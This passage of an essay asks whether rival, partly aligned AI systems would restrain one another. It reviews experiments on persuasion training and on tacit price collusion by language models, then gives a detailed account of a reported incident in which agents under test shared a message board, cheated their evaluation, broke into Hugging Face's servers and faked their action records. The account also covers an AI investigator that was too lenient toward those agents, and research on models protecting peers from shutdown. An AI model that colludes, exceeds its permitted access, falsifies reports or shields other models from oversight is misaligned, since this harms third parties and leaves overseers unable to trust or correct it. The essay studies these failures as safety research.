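In the comments on *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Jacob Cannell argued that Ruthenis had attacked a weak version of the case for rival AI systems. Cannell thought it quite unlikely that every system would be completely misaligned. The partly aligned ones would share a concern for people and form a coalition around it. Misaligned systems would have no such shared interest, since each seeks power for its own purposes, but they might form a coalition in response, out of necessity. Cannell compared the two groups to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. Ruthenis conceded that this was a better argument than the one he had answered, though he said many people do hold the weaker one.

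Some arithmetic supports Cannell's idea that people could be the natural centre of such a group. Suppose five systems each give human welfare a weight of 0.2 and a private aim a weight of 0.8, and that no two private aims are alike. If they average their preferences, human welfare keeps its weight of 0.2, because all five share it, while each private aim falls to 0.8 ÷ 5 = 0.16. Human welfare then has the largest weight, although every member cares four times as much about something else. With five members, this happens whenever each gives human welfare a weight of more than one sixth. The effect is related to how competing advisers' biases can cancel out.

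The members might not average their preferences, though. They could divide the universe and go their separate ways, and someone would still have to provide the resources to protect people. Suppose protection takes 1 unit of resources and is worth 0.4 units to each of the five members. None would provide it alone. Together they value it at 2 units, so if each contributes 0.2, each comes out 0.2 ahead. But each would do even better if the other four provided everything, and if all of them wait for the others, people go unprotected.

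Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* makes this argument about people who share power. It favours spreading power widely, because many people who each value something a little may together be willing to pay for it. But it warns against dividing power so finely that nobody can compel contributions, and suggests taxation as the remedy. A coalition of partly aligned AI systems would need a similar way to make its members contribute.

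A coalition of AIs that care a little about people would also have to keep out AIs that only pretend to care. DeepCent-2 passed the tests its own government ran, and a system like it would have good reason to claim that it cared. The coalition would also have to win, and it would fight at a disadvantage because its opponents could expand without pausing to keep the Earth habitable.

The history is less encouraging than Cannell suggests. The Allies included Stalin's Soviet Union, which had little concern for democracy, so their coalition was partly one of necessity too. Britain and France went to war in 1939 over the invasion of Poland, but Poland ended the war under Soviet control even though the Allies won.

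### One ruler or five

Whether people are safer with several AI systems than with one depends on what a single system can do against the others. As an illustrative calculation, suppose that people have no leverage left and that there are n systems, each with an independent chance k of caring enough about people to keep them safe when it has the power to.

If one system rules alone, people are safe with a chance of k. With several systems, there are two extreme possibilities:

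- One caring system can protect people from all the rest. People are then safe unless every system fails to care, which gives a chance of 1 − (1 − k)^n.
- Any one system that does not care can ruin things for everybody. People are then safe only if every system cares, which gives a chance of k^n.

Suppose each system independently has a 0.2 chance of caring about people (k = 0.2). Under a single ruling system, people then have a 0.2 chance of being safe. With five systems (n = 5), the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 0.67, if one system that cares can protect people. If one system that doesn't care can ruin them, all five must care, and the chance is 0.2^5, or about 0.0003. Cannell's coalition falls between these two cases. If the systems are equally strong and the larger coalition wins, at least three of the five must care.

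| Chance that each system cares enough | One ruler | Five systems, one carer can protect people | Five systems, the majority wins | Five systems, one defector can ruin people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.001 | 0.0000003 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9997 | 0.94 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.9999997 | 0.999 | 0.77 |
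| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The number of systems makes no difference in the top and bottom rows, because either no system can care about people or every system is certain to. In between, if one carer can protect people, dividing authority among five systems helps most when k is about one third, where it raises the chance of safety by about 0.53. If one defector can ruin people, dividing authority does the most harm when k is about two thirds, where it lowers the chance of safety by the same amount.

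The coalition column gives weaker support than one might expect to the idea that rivals check one another. When fewer than half of all systems would care about people, people are better off with a single ruling system than with a vote among five, because the systems that care will usually lose. Cannell's argument therefore works best if developers are already fairly good at alignment, unless the systems that care are stronger or better organised than their opponents.

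Nobody knows which column is right, so developers would have to judge how likely each is. Suppose that either one carer can protect people or one defector can ruin them. With k = 0.2, five systems are a better bet than one if the probability that one carer is enough is above about 30 per cent. With k = 0.8, it must be above about 70 per cent. Developers who doubt that their training works therefore need less confidence that one carer is enough before they divide authority, since a single ruler would probably be a disaster anyway. Developers who are nearly sure that their training works have more to lose by dividing authority, and should want good evidence that four carers could protect people from one defector.

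These figures assume that each system turns out well or badly independently of the others. If they all share one flaw in training, either all of them care or none do, and every column of the table matches the column for one ruler. With k = 0.2, a shared flaw would lower the chance of safety from 0.67 to 0.2 if one caring system is enough to protect people, but raise it from 0.0003 to 0.2 if one defector is enough to ruin them. Training each system differently would therefore make people safer in the first case but less safe in the second.

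AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) retells *AI 2027* with three leading American companies instead of one, with OpenBrain only a month ahead of the other two. The change reflects the start of 2026, when several companies seemed to be competing for the lead. If their systems share many of the same flaws, having three companies might provide little more of a check than having one.

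The calculation also treats k as fixed, although rivalry could change it. As the month's delay showed, a system may care enough to spare people when it is alone but too little when it is in a race. Competition might also make systems care less over time. If having four rivals lowered k from 0.2 to less than about 0.044, people would be worse off with five systems than with one, even if one caring system could protect them from all the others.

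### When one carer can protect people

The answer depends partly on whether it is easier to attack people or to defend them. Someone who wants to poison a city's water needs to reach only one reservoir, while the defender has to guard them all. Disease may favor the attacker even more, because an outbreak spreads by itself. When attack is this much easier, one defector is enough, and Greenblatt notes that the more rogue AI systems there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from killing large numbers of people, for example with a pandemic.

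However, defence may come to require few resources. One of Soares's critics estimated that several superintelligent guards for each person would use few resources compared with keeping that person alive. He was explaining how an AI ruler could stop people from building a rival to it, but such guards could presumably protect people as well. A system with a small share of the world's resources might then keep everyone safe from systems with much larger shares, though it would have to put the guards in place before an attack.

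A system that cares about people but cannot defend them may be able to give other systems resources in exchange for leaving people alone, as Safer-4 did. This takes more care than sparing people does. Suppose one system out of five cares, each of the other four could destroy the Earth, and each demands one per cent of the universe for leaving it intact. The caring system must then give up four per cent. A system willing to sacrifice only a billionth of its resources for people would spare them if the decision were its own, but it would not give up that much. A rival may also want the Earth in particular, as in Christiano's example of a system that would like to turn it into a giant data centre.

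If bargaining fails, the system that cares about people may have to fight, and the fighting would take place where people live. It would be under the same pressure as its rival to grow quickly and seize resources. It might conclude that it must damage the Earth now to avoid losing it altogether, or it might surrender to spare people a war and leave them to whatever the winner intends.

### Threats against people

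Care can also put people in danger. An AI system that wants something from a caring rival can threaten to hurt people unless the rival complies. It would have no reason to make that threat to an indifferent rival, which would not concede anything to prevent the harm.

The danger of extortion grows with how much a system cares about people. Suppose a system would give up to ten per cent of what it owns to save them. A rival that is indifferent to people could then demand nearly ten per cent for leaving them alone. If the first system would give up only a trillionth, there is almost nothing to extort. People may thus be fairly safe from threats if the systems care very little about them, but a system that cares a good deal makes them more attractive as hostages. This danger appears only when authority is divided, because a single ruler has no rivals to threaten it.

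A caring system could try to remove the motive for such threats by never giving in to them. That works if its rivals believe it will hold firm. A rival that doubts this might hurt some people to test it, and in a group of five there may be several rivals to convince. Greenblatt thinks it fairly unlikely that AI systems will set out to harm people for any reason, but he expects that threats of this sort could lead to outcomes worse than death. Christiano worried about a more ordinary version, in which systems that can't easily take over threaten people directly to make them back down, then carry out the threat.

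In the slowdown ending, nobody takes hostages, but DeepCent-2 could have noticed how much Safer-4 cared about Americans and asked for more.

### The wrong kind of care

A system might care about people in a way they would hate. After Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in the race ending, it breeds creatures that resemble people about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit in imitation offices, look at reports and happily approve of everything, which satisfies some of the drives that Agent-4 acquired in training. The reader who brought up peaches and apples listed other possibilities. A system with a small leftover wish about the Earth might want to make it beautiful, rid it of cancer or fill it with rewarding work for a personal assistant, and any of these could go badly for the people living there. Even a system that wants people to live might keep them in a shelter while its factories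 boil the oceans, because sheltering them would, Greenblatt thinks, take fewer resources than preserving the Earth.

Soares thought that most forms of slight kindness would go wrong. A system might grant every wish, so that only the most careful people survived what they asked for. It might also improve people until they were no longer themselves. He suspected that humans who met a young alien species would likewise teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

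Christiano disagreed. He thought that if the aliens could speak and said they would consider the proposed help as bad as murder, most people would try something else. Letting others decide for themselves is a common part of kindness, and a system does not need a complete theory of what people want in order to avoid killing them. By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned system might keep people alive and reshape them to its own taste.

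That would count as survival only in the thinnest sense. It also affects k, which should count only systems whose care people would recognise as care. If Soares is right, k may be much lower than the chance that a system cares about people in some way. A group of five could then include several systems that care about people but none that would protect people as they are. It could also include two that fight over what people should become.

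## Experiments with competing language models

Researchers can test parts of this argument on today's language models by checking whether models with differing aims restrain one another, whether competition changes how models treat people, and whether the models keep competing at all. No model in these experiments could overpower anyone, so the results are better evidence about whether models care about people and make side deals with one another than about what happens once people have lost their leverage.

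### A debate between assigned values

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues recommend "managed misalignment" instead of trying to align every AI system perfectly, which they consider mathematically impossible. People would keep a varied population of AI systems with different, partly overlapping goals, and the systems closest to human interests would cooperate to stop any other from dominating. This is much like the coalition of partly aligned systems that Cannell described.

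The researchers tested the idea by having language models debate ten ethical questions. One was how to stop the exploitation of nature, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation", and others concerned euthanasia, free speech and a universal basic income. The researchers prompted some models to put human welfare first, some to favour the environment or the economy, and some to pursue arbitrary goals.

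One group consisted of commercial models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok, and the other of open models, which anyone can download and run. The models took turns commenting and kept the last ten comments in memory. A debate ended after 50 comments or 45 minutes, or earlier if the speakers began to repeat themselves. At three points in each debate, a "red agent" tried to disrupt any agreement. A human expert in AI ethics played this role with the commercial models. With the open models, the researchers used Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, two other open models, and told them to argue for extreme or contrarian positions. The debates produced 1,029 comments.

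| | Commercial models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Red agents | One human expert | Two AI models |
| Most clusters of distinct ideas | 5 | More than 12 |
| Changes of opinion | Few | Many |
| Most easily influenced | Llama | OpenChat |

To detect changes of opinion, the researchers scored each comment from 0 to 1 for stability. Closeness in meaning to recent comments made up 40 per cent of the score, and steadiness in complexity and in emotional tone made up 30 per cent each. A score below the topic's threshold counted as a change of opinion. Suppose a model repeats its position on euthanasia, but in one angry sentence instead of a calm paragraph. The comment might score 0.9 for meaning, 0.4 for complexity and 0.2 for tone, or 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.54 overall. If the threshold were 0.6, the comment would count as a change of opinion even though the position was the same.

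One test for attributing a change to a red agent was whether a provocative comment was close to the change in time and meaning, but the comment could come shortly after the change as well as before it. Only the researchers checked the scores against the debates. The *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI* lists thirteen open models, but the list does not match the names in the results.

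Even if the scores are accurate, they show only that the open models disagreed more, which the researchers treat as resilience. A group that never agrees can't agree on something harmful. But a model that is easily persuaded to drop a harmful position is also easily persuaded to adopt one, and the two red agents did most of the persuading in the open group. Their comments were also the most likely to favour harming people. Both groups generally kept supporting the protection of people, so the debates contained little harm to check.

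King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) adds that the rigidity of commercial models made them harder to correct if they had already gone wrong. The published experiments do not include a commercial model that starts from a harmful position and faces rival models that try to change that position. The comparison between the two groups is also uneven, since one faced a single human and the other faced two AI models.

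A more basic problem is that a model that argues for the environment because a researcher prompted it to is doing what a person wants, so it may be no less aligned than the model that argues for people. The model arguing for the environment also had nothing to gain by winning. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues describe a simulated environment with resources and shared tasks, but their results cover only what the models wrote, and a model can express an opinion about euthanasia without having to act on it. The commercial models were also from 2024 or earlier, and their makers had replaced them several times before the study appeared.

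According to the supplement, if AI agents explore different possibilities and have unrelated objectives, the chance that all of them become harmful falls exponentially as their number grows. That is true of independent agents, but it helps people only if one harmless agent can restrain the rest, as in the most hopeful case for five rival systems. The study's results also cast doubt on whether AI models are independent. The commercial models had similar ethical profiles, which Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues think may come from shared biases in their training data. Other researchers have found that leading models share many errors.

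Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues base their impossibility proof on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every computer program, whether it will stop. They imagine an AI agent that runs another program internally and whose answers settle down only if that program stops. A procedure that could tell whether every agent's answers settle down would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. This rules out a test that works on every agent, but it does not show that any particular agent is unsafe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept a similar proof and conclude that developers should build systems whose safety they can prove from the start. For example, a system could stop after a fixed number of steps and replace any answer that fails a check, although somebody would still have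 to write a check that captures human values. The proof also gives no reason to prefer many systems to one, because a population of rival AI systems is also a computation, and no general procedure can tell whether such a population will settle into something safe.

### Training to win customers, votes and attention

Managed misalignment takes each system's values as given, but competition might change them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether models become less honest as they learn to win over an audience. In the Scott Alexander essay that the title alludes to, Moloch stands for competition that drives everyone to sacrifice something they value.

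El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote two sales pitches for each of 1,024 real products. GPT-4o mini then played twenty customers with different life stories, who commented on the pitches and chose between them. The researchers trained each model to imitate the pitch most customers preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou repeated this with campaign statements for political candidates and with social media posts about news stories. They then gave the models new products, candidates and stories, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

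The table gives the share of harmful outputs before and after training with text feedback.

| Harm | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
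| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

Harm increased in nine of the ten cases, all except Llama's social media posts. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In another, it raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. According to El and Zou, this happened even though they had explicitly told the models to be truthful.

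Training also made Llama's sales pitches more effective. Simulated customers chose the trained model's pitches over the original's about 56 per cent of the time, and real people did so at about the same rate, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Most of the increases in harm are small. The abstract reports 14 per cent more deceptive marketing, but in 1,024 pitches that would mean about 27 misleading ones instead of 23. The largest increase, 188.6 per cent, would mean about 49 false posts instead of 17. The abstract also pairs Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

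When El and Zou gave the simulated audience demographic profiles instead of life stories, misleading sales pitches and populism still rose by nearly a fifth on average. But disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effects on sales pitches and populism therefore look the most reliable, though people may disagree about whether populist rhetoric is harmful.

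The experiment measured honesty, not care for customers, but it gives a reason to worry about care too. A single pass through about a thousand examples made the models slightly less honest. If a model cared slightly about its customers, the same training would do nothing to preserve that care, and would weaken it wherever caring lost a sale.

Rivalry was only indirectly responsible for the changes in the models, however. During training, each model's drafts competed with one another, and a monopolist that wanted to sell more could train a model in the same way. The models changed because they earned approval from an audience that could not check the facts. Rivalry between companies matters because a company that won't train its models this way may lose customers to one that will. A rule that binds every company could prevent this. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election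 material, OpenAI's system rejected the job, but they found no comparable limit on training for sales or social media.

The sellers also could not criticise each other's pitches. If a rival could have told the customers that the watch case was not silicone, the false claim might have lost the sale. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for exposing mistakes in mathematics, competition kept the judge reliable for longer. El and Zou also suggest that real users might punish invented claims that simulated users miss.

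Whether rivalry reduces a system's honesty or care thus seems to depend on what the system has to do to win. Competing to find faults that an engineer can confirm should keep the city's auditors honest, but competing to please the council could damage the council's judgment, as Drexler feared.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Competition can also fail because rivals stop competing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit. Each saw both firms' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, and could leave notes for itself. The two could not exchange messages, and nobody told either one that its rival was an AI system.

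Suppose a product costs 1 to make. Under their formula for how customers respond to prices, both firms would charge about 1.47 if each maximised its own profit in the current round. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

| Prices | First firm's profit per round |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 |
| First firm charges 1.65, second charges 1.92 | 41.2 |
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 |

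A firm that undercuts its rival gains about 7 in that round. If this starts a price war that cuts both firms' prices to 1.47, the firm loses about 11 in every later round. Two firms that expect undercutting to start a price war may therefore both keep their prices up, which is a side deal even though they never discuss it. Customers then pay about 30 per cent more than they would under competition.

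GPT-4 did much the same. Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices generally ended above the competitive level with both. When the instructions repeated that the agent should protect profits, the firms' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower with the other set, which reminded the agent that a lower price usually sells more. Merchants who meant no harm could easily have written either set. The researchers report similar results with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and when the firms used different pricing algorithms.

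Fear of price wars was part of the reason. The agents' notes contained 239 sentences about price wars, and 221 of them were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To see whether such notes affected prices, the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a warning against price wars. The agent's price rose by 0.039 on average. A note in favour of undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

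High prices do not prove that sellers have a side deal. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel lasts only if sellers expect to be punished for undercutting the others. Agents might also keep prices high because they have misunderstood the market, which would call for a different remedy. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents lowered their prices only slightly after a rival did. Under the instructions that led to the highest prices, one firm's cut from 1.92 to 1.65 would be followed on average by a cut of only about 0.03 by the other firm in the next round. The agents seem to have overestimated the risk of a price war, given how their rivals behaved.

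More sellers can make coordination harder. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports how far prices rose above the competitive level with different numbers of agents.

| Number of sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 5 | 3% |

Adding a third seller did not help customers, but adding a fourth and fifth did. Coordination also broke down when a language model faced an older kind of pricing algorithm, which could not interpret the model's attempts to cooperate. That supports Drexler's view that people should use different systems.

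Differences between agents do not always help, though. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, so competition should push prices down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full price history and set a new price each round could still keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds, moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. But when the researchers paired agents with different arrangements, one sometimes set a very high price and the other stayed just below it. The first would then briefly cut its price to win some customers before raising it again. Both agents' prices could remain well above cost.

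These results partly support Drexler's advice to limit what AI systems remember and observe. The same model could compete or coordinate depending on the information it received and how often it acted. Regulators would therefore have to inspect how a company has set up its pricing agent, as well as the model and its instructions. A company that profits from high prices has little reason to choose a setup that lowers them.

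Real sellers may also have ways to communicate. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, the company's simulation of running a vending business. The models could communicate by means other than their prices, and did so to collude.

### Whether care would lower the price

These experiments do not show whether instructions to treat customers well would help. Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions that described the pursuit of profit differently, but neither asked the agent to consider customers. Bichler and colleagues used neutral instructions for the agents that worked from summaries. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a separate conversation whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no, so an agent's assurances are a poor guide to its prices. El and Zou's models became less truthful despite instructions to be truthful, but their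 training had rewarded persuasion.

The demand formula in the experiment by Fish and colleagues can at least show how much sellers would need to care about customers. Suppose each seller tries to maximize its own profit plus some fraction of the benefit that customers get from the market. With a fraction of 0.2, it would give up 20 cents of profit to make customers a dollar better off. The table compares the price when each seller does the best it can by itself with the common price that suits them both best.

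| Weight each seller gives customers | Price if they compete | Price if they coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| 0.2 | 1.38 | 1.80 |
| 0.4 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Customers pay less to two indifferent sellers that compete than to two that coordinate and give customers' welfare a weight of 0.4. When sellers care only a little, competition helps customers more than the care does. The order reverses at a weight of about 0.49. Above that, customers do better if the sellers coordinate, because both sellers share an interest in customers' welfare and together give it about as much weight as their combined profits. A side deal between such sellers would lower prices, but a regulator who saw two AI systems coordinating could not tell from that alone whether their weights were above or below 0.49.

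## AI agents that could have reported one another

The sellers in the pricing experiments had nobody to report each other to. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to be taking a test separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them went on to break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and none of the 1,200 warned a person.

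The fullest account of the agents' behavior is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents thought and did.

The test, called ExploitGym, asks each agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. By mistake, 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. An agent with an impossible task left a message asking others for help, which grew into a shared board. Over five days the agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Most were looking for a way to fool a program they thought would check how they had done the task, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more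 about it. OpenAI was not using that program to check them.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's machines, gained control of one group of servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

### The agents that did not join

About 500 agents used the board but did not join the attack, and few of them seem to have objected to it. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that agents came and went as their test runs began and ended. Many of the 500 were therefore probably not running during the attack.

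Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them soon joined, so at most 53 did not. About 450 agents stayed out, and nearly all of them were therefore among the other 667. The investigators give no separate account of these 450. Since agents that arrived during the attack usually joined it very quickly, most of the 450 had probably stopped before it began or arrived after it had died down.

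| What the agents did | Number |
|---|---|
| Used the message board | About 1,200 |
| Joined the attack | About 700 |
| Were on the board well before the attack and stayed out of it | At most 53 of 533 |
| Considered alerting people | 3 to 6 |
| Alerted people | 0 |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the board. The investigators found transcripts mainly by searching for signs of the board, so they learned little about agents that had not come across it.

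Agents joined quickly once the attack looked promising. Only about a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part until one showed it could get data out of Hugging Face. Within hours, more than 90 per cent were taking part. In the earlier calculation about the city's auditor, an indifferent system also changed its behaviour abruptly once a plot seemed likely to succeed.

The investigators describe one agent that refused outright. It noticed that another agent was probably using a Hugging Face account to run harmful code and decided, in their paraphrase, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." It did not alert anyone outside the board. A different agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but carried on with the rest of the attack. The investigators may have missed other refusals, because they searched all the transcripts for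 agents that thought of alerting people but ran no similar search for agents that refused.

In one case an agent did stop another for the sake of an outsider. The first agent asked the board for consent to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact or manipulation, and the first obeyed. In a LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a reader noticed that the vetoing agent had also made the discoveries that started the attack.

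The agents often checked one another when their own projects were at risk. They developed rules for telling others to hold, stop or wait for an owner's approval, and posted about 3,800 messages to coordinate their work. When one agent found that someone had overwritten its work despite a hold, it suspected somebody reckless or malign and decided to post a veto. After a case of mistaken identity, 19 agents began signing their messages so that others could confirm who had sent them. The agents could evidently notice misconduct and object to it, but they seldom did so on behalf of anyone who was not on the board.

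### Why nobody raised the alarm

The agents' instructions said that an agent would fail if it used any method except the intended one, and many agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One of them gave its reasons for going ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

The few agents that thought about alerting people gave different reasons for not doing it. One had found exposed passwords and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and decided not to use the secrets it had found, but thought there was no user to tell. Other agents treated the board as the proper authority. One of them saw a private key in some records and called for urgent containment, but addressed the call to the other agents.

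OpenAI had apparently not given the agents an obvious way to report one another, which may partly explain their silence. But the agents spent days looking for ways around other obstacles, and Wijk and colleagues found that even those that complained of having no way to report did not look for one. By then the agents had internet access, and at least one could have sent email.

The investigators also had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but they did not have time to check its work carefully. An agent could have several motives. The system classified 97 as seeking information about the scoring program, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as following an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers or the group.

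Some agents helped the group by running experiments that would probably make them fail their own test but would give the others useful information. When one agent hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". Many of the volunteers thought they were giving up little because they believed they had already spoiled their chances of passing. One agent that still expected to pass dropped its experiment after deciding that the risk to its own result was too high.

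This regard for peers could make a report less likely, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent's report would end the cheating for everyone. Let b be what each agent expects to gain from the cheating, n the number of other agents, and d the weight that the reporting agent gives to each of them. Let h be the benefit of a report to people, c the weight the agent gives to that benefit, and r any reward for reporting. The agent will report if

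c × h + r > b + d × n × b

If b = 0.1, d = 0.01 and n = 700, with everything measured in passed tests, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.01 × 700 × 0.1 = 0.8. It would be only 0.1 if the agent gave its peers no weight, so giving each peer a weight of one per cent makes silence eight times as attractive. With seven peers instead of 700, the right-hand side would be 0.107, and the same weight would hardly matter.

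Drexler argued that a plot is harder to hide when more systems have to stay silent. That is true if each system cares only about itself, but if they care about one another, every additional member gives the rest another reason not to report. The agent that spoke of saving hundreds reasoned in much the same way, from the number it could save.

If OpenAI had promised a pass to any agent that reported cheating, r would have been 1, and an agent with these numbers would have reported even if it gave people no weight. This is the kind of incentive Brin wants. The instructions Wijk and colleagues describe covered how each agent should do its own task, and nobody seems to have offered the agents anything for reporting one another.

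The agents' regard for one another may have come from training. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had in some cases been trained to work together. OpenAI also says that the model behind most of the attack was trained while an earlier, unintended message board was available. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. If the notes helped them earn reward, training would have strengthened the habit of asking for and giving help. The investigators could not test this, because how the behaviour arose was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

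### What the incident can show

These agents were not rivals. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were instances of one unreleased research model, and the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. They had similar tasks, so a cheat that worked for one would probably work for all, and none was assigned to audit another. The incident therefore can't show what would happen if the city bought its planner and its auditor from different companies and paid the auditor for every fault it found.

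This case is better evidence about partial alignment because neither model was a "helpful-only" version, which developers train to do whatever a user asks. The agents' ethical doubts also suggest that they gave some weight to people outside the test, or at least to rules that protect those people. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. That left the models' own restraint, which Wijk and colleagues found rarely changed what the agents did. Partly aligned rivals may therefore fail to report one another if they have a common interest and nobody rewards reporting or has told them to do it.

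None of the 1,200 agents warned a person. The chance that at least one would do so depends heavily on whether they decided independently. If they did, and each had a 1 in 400 chance of giving a warning, the chance of at least one warning was 1 − 0.9975^1200, or about 95 per cent. So either each agent's chance was lower than that or the agents decided alike. The second explanation is plausible, because nearly all of them were copies of one model and could read one another's arguments for carrying on. A group of 1,200 copies may therefore be only slightly more likely than a single copy to produce a warning.

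OpenAI could have ended these agents' runs at any time. That power can deter an agent only if the agent expects someone to use it, and these agents hardly considered the possibility. They often thought about how to get past automatic security checks, but only very rarely about whether a person might notice.

Even if an agent had reported the others, OpenAI might not have prevented the attack. On 27 June, two weeks before it, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using an improvised message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected system offline and resumed its security tests on 7 July, before its incident-response leaders had understood the importance of the messages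 between agents. OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

### An AI investigator that took the agents' side

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). No team could read them in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This meant that one AI system was checking others, and in some transcripts it was checking copies of itself.

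The AI investigator was often too lenient with the agents. One agent in the attack had submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the investigator reported this without making clear that it was malicious and deceptive. The researchers then had a second AI investigator review the case. Because the other agents on the board had approved the behaviour, the second investigator suggested that the first might have made it sound worse than it was.

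Wijk and colleagues did not see either investigator plainly lie, but they were not confident that they would have caught a lie. Both investigators could also have made an honest mistake by adopting the point of view of the agent whose reasoning they were reading, which would affect someone relying on the report much as a lie would. Changing the instructions helped somewhat, and the researchers spot-checked what they could. They say they could not have understood the incident nearly as quickly without AI help.

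The transcripts were not wholly reliable either, because in at least 96 of them the agents had faked part of the record of their own actions. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious tests, and the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program rather than people. But an honest auditor working from such records could still be wrong.

Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised the terms of the investigation. OpenAI set the dates and could remove any information that was not already public. The investigators could answer only seven agreed questions and had no access to the main model. One reader called it unacceptable to have a model that had taken part read the transcripts, because the method would fail badly if the models really were conspiring. Another asked whether the team could have used a different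 developer's model. Someone pointed out in reply that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more information after their first access proved insufficient.

The most serious complaint was that investigators who hope to be invited back depend on the company they are investigating. Publius wanted the branches of government to avoid this kind of dependence. METR accepted no payment, but did accept computing credits it valued at about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they made some editing choices partly because they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators. They stand by the report's conclusions and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed.

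### Models that protect other models

No model at OpenAI had the job of checking another, but an experiment can assign that job. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave models ordinary tasks that affected whether people would shut down another model. The instructions didn't ask the models to protect it. In one set-up, described in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), a model graded its peers as a critic and learned about its relationship with a peer only from documents it came across during the task.

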